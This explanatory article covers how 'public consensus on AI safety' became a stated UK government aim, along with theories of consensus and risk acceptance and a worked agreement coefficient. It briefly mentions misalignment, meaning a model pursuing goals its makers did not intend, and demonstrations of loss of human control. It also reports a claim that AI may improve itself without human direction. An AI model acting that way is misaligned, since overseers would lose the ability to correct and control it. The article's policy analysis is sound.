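# Public consensus on the safety of AI models as an aim of government taskforces

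## How public consensus on AI safety came to be named as a government aim

Public consensus on the safety of AI models means broad agreement in a population about how safe those models are, with no large group dissenting. In June 2023 the British trade magazine ITPro described this consensus as a purpose of a new government unit, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers had instead written about public trust in AI, which they wanted chiefly because they expected it to speed up AI's use. The unit has since changed its name three times, a second taskforce has appeared alongside it, and in November 2026 a prime minister included public confidence in AI in a list of international safety demands.

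A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An evaluation is a test of what such a model can do or tends to do. Testers might prompt a model repeatedly to see whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack. Either the developer or an outside body may run the test. A taskforce, in British government, is a temporary unit with its own head, its own budget and direct access to ministers. Ministers modelled this one on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic.

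### ITPro's wording and the government's

On 18 June 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, would chair the taskforce. In ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*, Rory Bathgate wrote that the taskforce, with help from companies and specialists, would "establish public consensus on the safety of machine learning (ML) models". He added that it would "improve public perception of foundation models" by clearly assessing the risks of different systems.

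Those two aims are compatible only if the assessments find AI models safe. If the public agreed that the models were dangerous, it would have reached a consensus on their safety, but its perception of them would have worsened. Bathgate did not explain which result he had in mind, or who would have to agree with whom.

The government had launched the taskforce two months earlier, on 24 April, with £100 million of initial funding. In its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government presented public trust as a means to economic growth. The taskforce would work with the AI sector on the safety and reliability of foundation models. That work would support "public trust in these systems and drive their adoption". Adoption might triple national productivity growth, according to research that the release does not name. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary,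 wanted the public and business to have "the trust they need to confidently adopt this technology". The Cabinet had agreed a week before on the importance of "retaining public confidence" in the use of AI.

Trust of this kind is a person's willingness to rely on something. A taskforce could raise average trust and still leave the country split, because a government that wants adoption needs enough willing users but doesn't need everyone to agree.

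The June announcement of Hogarth's appointment, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, is closer to ITPro's article. Bathgate evidently worked from the announcement, since he quotes the same statement by Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, and repeats the companies' promise to give the taskforce early access to their models. Officials wrote in the announcement that the work would be vital in "building public confidence" in the use of AI. They also mentioned bringing together experts from government, industry and academia, and "shared safety and security standards" between countries.

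Neither release contains the word "consensus". The unit called itself the Frontier AI Taskforce from September 2023, and the word is also missing from its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and its second (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), published at the end of October. In the third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote of "the consensus that was forged in Bletchley", meaning the declaration that 28 countries signed at the AI Safety Summit there in November 2023. That declaration was an agreement between states that AI "poses significant risks". Ministers also used the word in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to a consultation, but they were hoping that AI tools might improve "democratic deliberation and consensus" in general, not discussing the safety of models.

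On the published record, the phrase was the magazine's own. An unpublished briefing could have contained it, though nothing in the article points to one. More probably, Bathgate combined the June release's references to public confidence and to the shared standards that experts and governments were supposed to work out. The phrase described a more demanding aim than ministers had set themselves.

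### What the taskforce did and what it counted

In September 2023 the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its purpose narrowed. The April release had promised pilots in public services within six months and money for national AI infrastructure. In his first progress report, published on 7 September, Hogarth described the mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". His main examples of risk were models that could write software well enough to aid cyberattacks and models that could help someone misuse biology.

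The advisory board reflected that choice. Of its first seven members, three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and two were prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, joined to speak for the uses of AI "on the frontlines of society" and was the closest the board had to a representative of the public.

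Most of the early effort went into hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which exceeded 50 after eleven weeks. If this was the metric for "state capacity in frontier AI", he wrote, the taskforce had raised it by an order of magnitude. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) gives the total as 150 years by 30 October. In February 2024 he reported 168 and called the figure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

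The number made some sense in 2023, when it was unclear whether a government could test these models at all. But it measures what goes into a team rather than what the team achieves, so fifty researchers who never finished an evaluation would score as well as fifty who stopped a dangerous release. It also doesn't measure what people outside the team believed about AI.

No published target concerned public opinion. The two press releases and three progress reports contain no survey figure to reach, no baseline, and no plan to collect one. Other officials were studying opinion at the time. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023), which drew on six two-hour online focus groups of about seven people each. The focus groups finished on 5 June, two weeks before Hogarth's appointment,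 and the report was dated 4 September, three days before his first progress report. He did not mention it. The taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to steer technology, but assigned them to develop "social evaluations" of models.

When the taskforce addressed people other than its own specialists, it wanted them to worry more about AI. For the first day of the Bletchley summit, its researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations for ministers, officials and company leaders on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The researchers said they hoped to "raise awareness of frontier AI risk" and of the need for coordinated action before more capable systems arrived. The demonstrations are unlikely to have improved perceptions of foundation models in ITPro's sense.

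Days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the work would continue over the longer term in an AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under both names). Its first stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By February 2024 its staff had begun to test models before release. They examined whether a model helps people do serious harm with chemistry, biology or computers; how it affects individuals and society; what it can do when it acts on its own; and how well its built-in safeguards hold.

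The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its audience as primarily government officials. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives its mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and over two years it had studied more than 30 systems for that purpose. The official wording closest to ITPro's is in the same report, where AISI hopes to "promote a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". This is somewhat like consensus, but the understanding concerns how fast AI capabilities are growing, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether the models are safe.

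### Two outside plans from July 2023

Before the taskforce had reported anything, outsiders wrote recommendations for it, and two of them disagreed about how much, if at all, it should address the public.

In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, ranked the possible tasks from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, the "nice to haves". At P0, he said the taskforce should be able to send any prompt to any foundation model, usually through the company's ordinary programming interface, so that it could check the companies' claims about their own models. P1 was the development of tests for misuse and for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. P2 included studies of the effect on society, ideas for regulation and a six-monthly survey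 of the field by experts. Clark was wary of the survey because he thought that policy bodies spend too much time "producing paper" and that such reports can look like work without changing anything.

Clark's staffing list totals 15 to 20 people, one of them a communications professional. He thought messaging mattered because the taskforce could only succeed by convincing people in government and industry to build its tests into policy and product development, so he mainly wanted to persuade decision-makers. He also expected honest testing to produce some unwelcome news. Policymakers tended to assume that reliable evaluations already existed, and he thought it would be useful for the taskforce to show them how hard evaluation was.

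Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, put communication first in its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023). It proposed a website, ai.gov.uk, modelled on the government's Covid-19 dashboard, with a progress bar for each of the taskforce's main objectives. It also proposed fortnightly or monthly bulletins, press conferences, newspaper editorials, and private teaching sessions for MPs, peers and senior civil servants. Each month the taskforce would publish the AI companies' safety plans, collected through a voluntary questionnaire in which each company would, among other things, estimate how likely its AI was to cause human extinction. If a company declined to answer, the dashboard would show a blank or the taskforce's best guess.

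This plan aimed to form public opinion, and Conjecture openly stated what it wanted the public to learn: that nobody fully understands how these systems work or how to control them, and that "consensus on the societal-scale risk from AI is growing". The company also wanted the taskforce to state publicly that existing evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Conjecture argued that a test finds only the capabilities that testers happen to bring out, and that testers cannot know how many they have missed. If that is right, a taskforce could use its evaluations to warn people about a model but not to promise them that it was safe, and a public consensus that models are safe would need another basis.

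Hogarth's unit was much closer to Clark's plan than to Conjecture's. It hired researchers, negotiated access to models and built tests. It published three progress reports in its first eight months, while Conjecture's schedule would have produced at least eight bulletins. The reports read like letters to investors and recruits, and several end a section by inviting readers to apply for a job. This doesn't show that Clark persuaded anyone, because the June release already pointed towards safety research and Hogarth could have reached the same priorities without him. Neither plan included a way to find out what the public thought, before or after.

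### A second taskforce, and four guardrails

Three years later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and on 24 July launched a new unit, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically. The Cabinet Office, in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), gave its remit as transforming public services and unlocking "growth and prosperity across the country". Tech.eu noted in *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) that ministers offered little more detail. The announcement does not mention public trust, which the government had treated in April 2023 as a means to growth.

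Responsibility for AISI also passed to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the new taskforce sits, so one office now both promotes AI and tests it. Several people from 2023 are still involved. Ollie Ilott, who directed the first taskforce, heads the new one as its senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, whom Hogarth recruited from OpenAI in October 2023, became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth chairs AISI and was unhappy about the upheaval. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, he warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

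When the new ministers talked about public opinion, they began by accepting that people were worried. On his appointment, Narayan called the risks of AI real and wrote that "it is right that the British public shares those worries" (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*). In September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly, "I know how worried people are", and offered Britain as an honest broker for a single set of global standards (LBC, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

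The United States took a different course. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. The force is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", and must give the president a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It is also to reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, though Trump has not said what he wants from those conversations. Clayton himself said of the danger that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

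When Burnham took office in Britain, AI was a "largely peripheral" matter for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By the end of November it was near the top of his agenda. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he believed the attackers had used AI tools. AISI had also written to him about the growing risks. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement for the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027.

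The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), listed four guardrails for that agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
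4. "The public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm", with AI built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The last item added public confidence to the British government's own list of safety demands. This is still weaker than the consensus ITPro described, since many people can be confident while a large minority is not. But it goes further than the trust of April 2023, because confidence is now a condition of keeping AI safe and not only a help in selling it. *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, in IBTimes UK, left out confidence and summarised the item as ensuring that AI benefits the public. ITPro had done the opposite in 2023, when it added a claim about public opinion to its account of a government plan.

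The difference matters when someone has to check whether countries have kept to the compact. An inspector can find out whether a developer reported an incident or let outside testers in, but measuring public confidence means asking the public, and Burnham's office named no survey, threshold or date. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Such standards can specify how to test a model, but it is hard to see how they could specify what people should think of the result.

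## What public consensus on safety could mean, and why a government would want it

ITPro's phrase and Burnham's guardrail both leave open what people would be agreeing to. Someone who answers the question "is AI safe?" may have any of four propositions in mind:

1. This model is safe.
2. Its risks are acceptable, given its benefits.
3. The people in charge are controlling the risks.
4. These are the right rules.

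Whether a model is safe (proposition 1) is largely a factual matter that testers can investigate once people have settled what "safe" means. Whether its risks are acceptable (proposition 2) also depends on how much someone values what the model offers. Proposition 3 is about companies and officials, and proposition 4 is about policy. ITPro wrote of consensus on the safety of models, which is proposition 1. The "public confidence" that ministers wanted in 2023 is closer to proposition 3, and Burnham's hope that people will see AI as "a force for good, not harm" is closer to proposition 2.

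A person can accept proposition 4 and reject proposition 1. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital's IT manager thinks it is dangerous because criminals could use it to break into her systems, so she supports a rule that lets only vetted security teams use the model and keeps a record of what they ask it. If she came to believe the model was harmless, she would probably consider the vetting a waste of time. A campaign that persuaded people of proposition 1 could therefore weaken their support for proposition 4.

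### Safe for whom, and doing what

A model may be safe for a student who wants a poem explained but unsafe for someone in a mental health crisis. If a user is writing malware, the model may be safe for that user but unsafe for other people. How much a model is used also matters. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million will give it a thousand times in a billion conversations, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is safe.

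Psychologists encountered this problem with older technologies. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer acceptable levels of risk from the risks people already bore and the benefits they got in return. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead put the question directly to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, who judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants generally found current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. But when they adjusted each risk to the level they would accept, they allowed more risk where the benefit was greater, so they had no single level of risk below which everything counted as safe.

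*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Participants read that the ideal risk is zero, and that an acceptable risk is "good enough", meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. For each activity, they said whether it could be riskier, was acceptable now, or was too risky, and by what factor the risk would have to change. On this definition, a risk can become unacceptable without growing if someone finds an easy way to reduce it.

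The replication also shows that activities with similar perceived risks can have very different perceived benefits. One group of participants scored the activities for risk, giving 10 to the least risky, and another group scored them for benefit in the same way. Motor vehicles and smoking had similar risk scores, at 50 and 56, but very different benefit scores, at 60 and 13. Nuclear power scored 64 for risk, above motor vehicles, although car crashes kill and injure far more people every year.

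This is partly because people respond to more than the number of deaths. Participants in both studies rated every activity on nine characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The ratings fell into two broad dimensions. One was dread, which is associated with catastrophic and fatal consequences. The other was unfamiliarity, which is associated with new, delayed or poorly understood risks. Dread had more influence in the replication than in 1978, and involuntary and uncontrollable exposure contributed more to dread. Neither study included AI, and a sample of 83 people, each paid $3 for about an hour and a half of work, cannot represent a nation. But the ranking of risks was almost the same nearly forty years later in a very different group of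 people, so the pattern is probably not an accident of the sample.

Choice matters for AI because people encounter it in two ways, which the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) distinguishes. Some people choose to use a chatbot or a translation tool and can stop using it. Others are subject, often without knowing it, to an AI system that an employer or a benefits office has chosen. Going by the psychologists' findings, people would probably tolerate less risk from a system they didn't choose, even if the same model runs both kinds of system.

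Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a threshold of socially acceptable risk. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, later concluded that the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided. He argued that people do not accept risks in isolation but choose courses of action that carry risks. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car and, on another evening, delay the trip home until well after the bars have closed.

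Fischhoff proposed judging whole technologies instead, and calling a technology acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A large total benefit is not enough, because some people may still lose. He compared a middle-aged worker who lives by the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory opened next door. Both face the same emissions, but only the worker gets something in return. An AI system that screens job applicants could save thousands of firms money and still leave the applicants it wrongly rejects worse off. If 90 per cent of the public found its risks acceptable, it would be worth checking whether those applicants were in the other 10 per cent.

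### Forms of agreement

The most demanding form of consensus is unanimity. Landes (2017), in *Consensus and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that one strand of liberal thought treats the consent of every citizen as the ideal basis for political decisions. Writers in this tradition know that no country achieves this, so they look for the nearest substitute. Landes distinguishes two ways to compromise, which are to have fewer people agree to a whole proposal or to have everyone agree to less of it.

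Consensus as a large majority requires less than unanimity, and the next section discusses how to measure how large the majority must be. A majority can conceal a divided country. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters support one party and 40 the other, and that 54 of the 60 but only 16 of the 40 want AI companies to hold a licence. Licensing then has 70 per cent support overall, while most of the smaller party's voters don't want it. Cross-group agreement rules this out by requiring a majority within each relevant group as well as in the whole population. Someone still has to decide which groups are relevant. Obvious candidates include groups defined by party, age, sex, and whether people use AI or have it used on them.

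The philosopher John Rawls cared about why people agree, as well as how many do. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same basic institutions, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian may support religious toleration because they think each person answers to God for their own beliefs, while a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because they think ideas should compete freely. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to win.

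Independent testing of AI models could attract an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A believer in free markets might want buyers to know what they are buying, a socialist might want a check on corporate power, and a religious conservative might want to protect children. But Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, which is a much larger matter than rules for a product. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, also point out that the standard examples of overlapping consensus involve people who are all liberals of some kind. People who differ more deeply may have no conclusion in common.

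Dryzek and Niemeyer's alternative is meta-consensus, which is agreement about what counts as a legitimate position in a dispute. They divide an opinion on policy into values, beliefs about what a policy would do, and a preference for one option. People may agree or disagree on each. Their main example is a road through a protected rainforest in northern Australia. One group wanted to keep the road open for the sake of the local community. Another also wanted to keep it open, but valued the environment most and believed that tourism would help to protect the forest. A third valued the environment just as highly, believed the road harmed it, and wanted it closed. So two groups agreed on the policy without agreeing on values, and two agreed on values without agreeing on the policy. Applied to the licensing of AI companies, the scheme looks like this:

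| Part of an opinion | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone puts preventing harm above economic growth | Everyone accepts that both are legitimate aims, and people rank them differently |
| Beliefs | Everyone thinks licences would prevent serious harm | Everyone accepts that a reasonable person could believe this or doubt it |
| Preferences | Everyone wants licences | Everyone agrees that the choice is between a ban, licences and voluntary promises |

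Meta-consensus can prevent a vote in which every option loses to another. For example, three equal blocs of voters might be choosing among the options in the last row. The first prefers a ban, then licences, then promises. The second prefers licences, then promises, then a ban. The third thinks licences would only protect the big companies from competitors, so it prefers promises, then a ban, then licences. In two-way votes, a ban beats licences, licences beat promises, and promises beat a ban, each by two blocs to one. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If all three blocs saw the question as how strict the rules should be, none would rank licences, the middle option, last, and the cycle could not arise.

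People can reach a meta-consensus even when they intensely dislike each other's values. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a series of meetings in Colorado where 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights, advised the state government on HIV and AIDS. Neither side changed its values, and late in the process an argument about whether being gay was a choice nearly got out of hand. But both sides agreed that communities contain people with different moral outlooks and that prevention methods should suit that range. The resulting package included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked.

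Scientific consensus, unlike these forms of public consensus, is broad agreement among the researchers in a field, and it can exist while the public is divided. Almost all scientists accept that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is changing the climate, as Dryzek and Niemeyer note, yet researchers funded by the fuel industry have kept a public dispute going. Agreement among AI researchers would be relevant mainly to propositions 1 and 3. Researchers can estimate how often a model helps an attacker, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many attacks to accept in exchange for faster drug discovery.

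### Three awkward cases

Public consensus that a model is safe could mean a large majority, agreement across groups, or unanimity, but none of these definitions requires the belief to be true. Nearly everyone, in every party and age group, could believe a model is harmless even though it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A government could create that consensus by hiding its own test results, and it might find that easier than making the model safe. Agreement that a model is safe is therefore worth having only if people would change their minds when the evidence changed.

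Meta-consensus gives some protection here, since people who regard the doubters as reasonable will at least hear them out. But Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that political leaders can manipulate it, for example by attaching their side of a dispute to a popular symbol such as freedom. They suggest that a claim should not count as credible if the only research behind it comes from partisans or people whom partisans pay. By that standard, a developer's assurance that its model is safe would not be credible if it relied only on the developer's own tests.

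In the next case, half the public thinks that current models are safe and half thinks they are not, but 90 per cent of each half wants an independent regulator to decide which models companies may release. This is a cross-group agreement on the right rules, not a consensus on safety, so it would not satisfy ITPro's description. It may be more useful to a government, because the regulator can make a decision that both halves have authorised. But both halves may support the regulator because each expects to win. Nobody can know whether they agreed on the procedure itself until the regulator has ruled against one half and that half has accepted the result.

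Propositions 1 and 2 concern a named model, so even well-founded public agreement that the model is safe lapses when the developer replaces it, which may happen within a few weeks. Measuring opinion takes longer than that. Interviews for the Tony Blair Institute's survey ended on 4 June 2025, and the Institute published the results almost sixteen weeks later, on 22 September. The old agreement could even do harm if people assume that the new model is as safe as the old one. Agreement that the right people are in charge, or that the rules are right, can survive a change of model, so propositions 3 and 4 are better targets for a government that wants its work to last.

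### The case for aiming at agreement

Supporters of the aim can argue that AI will not spread without public acceptance, that rules last longer when every party's voters back them, and that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Each claim has some merit, but none is enough to justify seeking a consensus that models are safe.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, argues that low trust delays the adoption of useful technology. It gives the example of genetically modified crops, whose market remains small in many countries because people think badly of them. In its 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, 38 per cent named a lack of trust in AI's output as a barrier to using it, more than named any other barrier.

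Yet more than half of the adults in the same survey had used generative AI in the past year. Among people who used AI every week, 26 per cent regarded it as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users. The weekly users who saw a risk may still trust the tools they use, since someone can rely on a chatbot's summary of a report and worry about what chatbots do to jobs. But their answers show that people don't wait to be reassured about AI in general before they use it. The Institute describes trust and use as a "self-reinforcing spiral". A single survey cannot show how much of this effect comes from use increasing trust. If most of it does, a government could raise trust by encouraging use, without settling anything about safety beforehand.

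The adoption argument is stronger for systems that people don't choose. A patient cannot easily refuse the software that ranks a hospital's waiting list, so people object to such systems through courts, protests and elections. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, because it had combined personal data unlawfully. Germany's government announced the closure of all the country's nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and the protests that followed. The Institute wants to prevent a similar episode with AI. But a government that wants to avoid protests needs most people not to object strongly, which is much less than consensus.

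The argument that consensus makes rules last draws on Rawls's distinction between a truce and a moral agreement. If one party passes an AI law that only its own voters support, the other has good reason to repeal it after the next election. If it does, companies that planned around the law will have wasted their money. People who accept a rule for their own moral reasons still have reason to keep it after their side wins.

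Agreements can also last without shared reasons. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, mediators of planning and environmental disputes report that their deals hold even though the parties consent for different reasons and would often have preferred something else. AISI has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, but it tests models and does not license them, so it has given few voters a reason to object. It is also far from clear that AI rules should last. A testing standard written for the models of 2023 would be a poor fit for those of 2026, and wide public attachment to it could make it harder to replace. Voters can instead agree on who writes and revises the standards, and how often, and leave the contents open. That is a good solution, but it gives up on agreement about whether any particular model is safe.

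The most established argument for seeking consensus is that people should have a say in the risks they bear. Landes quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that liberals must be able to make social arrangements acceptable to "every last individual". Fischhoff adds that people care as much about how officials reach a decision as about the decision itself, and that they are right to. Even a technically perfect analysis of acceptable risk will worsen a dispute if officials offer it in place of a fair political process.

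However, having a say is different from agreeing. Everyone can vote in an election and many can still dislike the result. Fischhoff also thought it impossible to ask everyone about everything, because drawing out an informed judgement on risks and benefits takes long interviews and some technologies affect the whole planet. The most that researchers can get is guidance about the trade-offs that most people would accept if they understood them. Political theorists such as Iris Marion Young and Chantal Mouffe also worry that a demand for consensus can silence the people it is supposed to include. Appeals to the common good often favour whoever already has the power to define it, and people with unusual grievances come under pressure to set them aside. If a taskforce announced that it was establishing consensus on the safety of AI, a person whom an AI system had harmed might become an obstacle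 to that aim. Supporters of the aim can answer that she needs a procedure in which she is heard, and that broad agreement on such a procedure is still a kind of consensus, but this wouldn't oblige her to agree that the system is safe.

### Rescher's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected consensus as a political goal. In *Pluralism*, Rescher (1993) argued that a community needs arrangements that its members "can live with", which they accept because the available alternatives are worse. He called this acceptance acquiescence. His example, retold in Marsonet's *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism*, is the 1866 testimony of Robert E. Lee, the defeated Confederate general, to a committee of the US Congress. Lee was asked whether Southerners agreed with Washington's plans for them and were friendly towards the government. He replied, "I believe they entirely acquiesce in the government."

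Rescher preferred acquiescence for two reasons. First, he thought consensus was unrealistic, since people with different experiences will reach different conclusions even when all of them reason well. Second, he thought disagreement was useful. In the chapter *Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?*, he argued that pursuing general agreement deprives a society of the stimulus of rivalry, and he counted competing parties and opposing lawyers among the productive forms of conflict. This second reason has some force for AI safety, because researchers who distrust a model have a motive to look for faults that its admirers would miss.

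According to Marsonet, a government that adopted Rescher's view would try to minimise the number of people who strongly disapprove of a policy, whereas one seeking consensus would maximise the number who approve. For example, 60 per cent of the public might approve of one AI law and 40 per cent strongly disapprove. For a second law, 45 per cent might approve, 50 per cent mildly dislike it and 5 per cent strongly disapprove. A government following Rescher would choose the second law, even though fewer people approve of it, because fewer strongly disapprove.

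Lee's testimony supports Rescher's point less well than he intended. White Southerners acquiesced because they had just lost a war, and within about a decade many of them had helped to bring down the new state governments, often by violence. Rawls saw this weakness in a *modus vivendi*, which breaks down when the balance of power shifts. Acquiescence is also hard to tell from having no choice. Landes raises the same problem about tacit consent, the idea that people agree to a government by accepting its protection, since even a totalitarian state could claim consent on those terms. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her will not complain about it, so her silence shouldn't count in the software's favour.

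Rescher's partial answer, as Marsonet presents it, is that people can live with disagreement when the law maintains mutual respect between them, so that the losers in a dispute keep their rights. But then nearly everyone has to accept those laws and the standing of their opponents, which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer mean by meta-consensus. They argue that every defender of pluralism ends up relying on some agreement of this kind. Rescher himself allowed that consensus was one good to weigh among others. For AI, this leaves a government with a narrower aim than ITPro's. People who think a model is dangerous would need to know where it is in use, have a way to challenge it, and accept the procedure by which officials allowed it, but they would not need to agree that it is safe.

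## How agreement in a population can be measured

An average cannot show whether a population agrees. Suppose that 100 people in each of two invented towns, Aston and Barton, rate the safety of AI models on a five-point scale:

| Answer | Aston | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very unsafe | 10 | 40 |
| 2. Unsafe | 20 | 10 |
| 3. Neither | 40 | 0 |
| 4. Safe | 20 | 10 |
| 5. Very safe | 10 | 40 |

The average answer is 3 in both towns. In Aston, 80 people chose the midpoint or an answer one step from it. In Barton, nobody chose the midpoint and 80 people chose one of the two extreme answers. A minister who saw only the averages would conclude that people in the two towns hold similar views.

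The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To calculate it, a statistician squares each answer's distance from the average, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is about 1.10 in Aston and 1.84 in Barton, so the standard deviation distinguishes the two towns. It works less well when opinion is lopsided. If 90 people in a third town, Corfe, answer "very safe" and ten answer "very unsafe", the standard deviation is 1.20. That is higher than Aston's, although nine out of ten people in Corfe gave the same answer, because squaring gives a few distant answers a lot of weight.

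### Van der Eijk's coefficient

In 2001, the political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a coefficient of agreement, A. It is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when equal numbers of people choose each answer, and −1 when half the population is at each end of the scale.

To calculate A, picture the answers as a bar chart and cut it into horizontal layers, each as thick as the shortest bar still standing. Within a layer all the bars have the same height, so only the pattern of occupied and empty positions matters. If the occupied positions are next to each other, the layer's agreement is

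1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)

where K is the number of positions on the scale and S is the number occupied. On a five-point scale, a layer with one occupied position scores 1 and a layer with five scores 0.

A gap between occupied positions suggests rival camps, so van der Eijk multiplies this score by a second term, U, which measures how far the layer has a single peak. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives the formula:

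U = [(K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU] / [(K − 2) × (TU + TDU)]

TU and TDU are counts of the sets of three positions, taken in order, in which two are occupied and one is empty. A set counts toward TDU if the empty position is in the middle, which suggests division, and toward TU if it is at either end, which is consistent with a single peak. When a layer has no gap, TDU is zero and U is 1.

Barton's bottom layer has ten people at each of positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. Four sets have an empty middle (1-3-4, 1-3-5, 2-3-4 and 2-3-5) and two have an empty end (1-2-3 and 3-4-5). U is therefore (3 × 2 − 4 × 4)/(3 × 6), or about −0.56. Multiplying by 1 − 3/4 gives the layer a score of −0.14. The other 60 people in Barton form a layer at the two extremes. All three of its sets have an empty middle, so U is −4/3, and multiplying by 1 − 1/4 gives a score of −1.

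The last step is to average the layers, weighting each by its share of the population:

| Town | People at positions 1 to 5 | Share of town | Layer's agreement | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aston | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Aston | 0, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Aston | 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Barton | 10, 10, 0, 10, 10 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Barton | 30, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 |

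A is 0.35 in Aston, −0.66 in Barton and 0.60 in Corfe. Corfe therefore has more agreement than Aston when measured by A, but less when measured by the standard deviation. Someone mainly worried about Corfe's ten dissenters might still prefer the ranking by standard deviation.

*An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) recalculates A from van der Eijk's survey data, in which respondents placed Dutch political parties on a seven-point scale. A was 0.61 for the Labour party, PvdA, and 0.48 for the smaller D66. If people agree only this much about where a well-known party stands, a much higher figure for the safety of AI models would be surprising.

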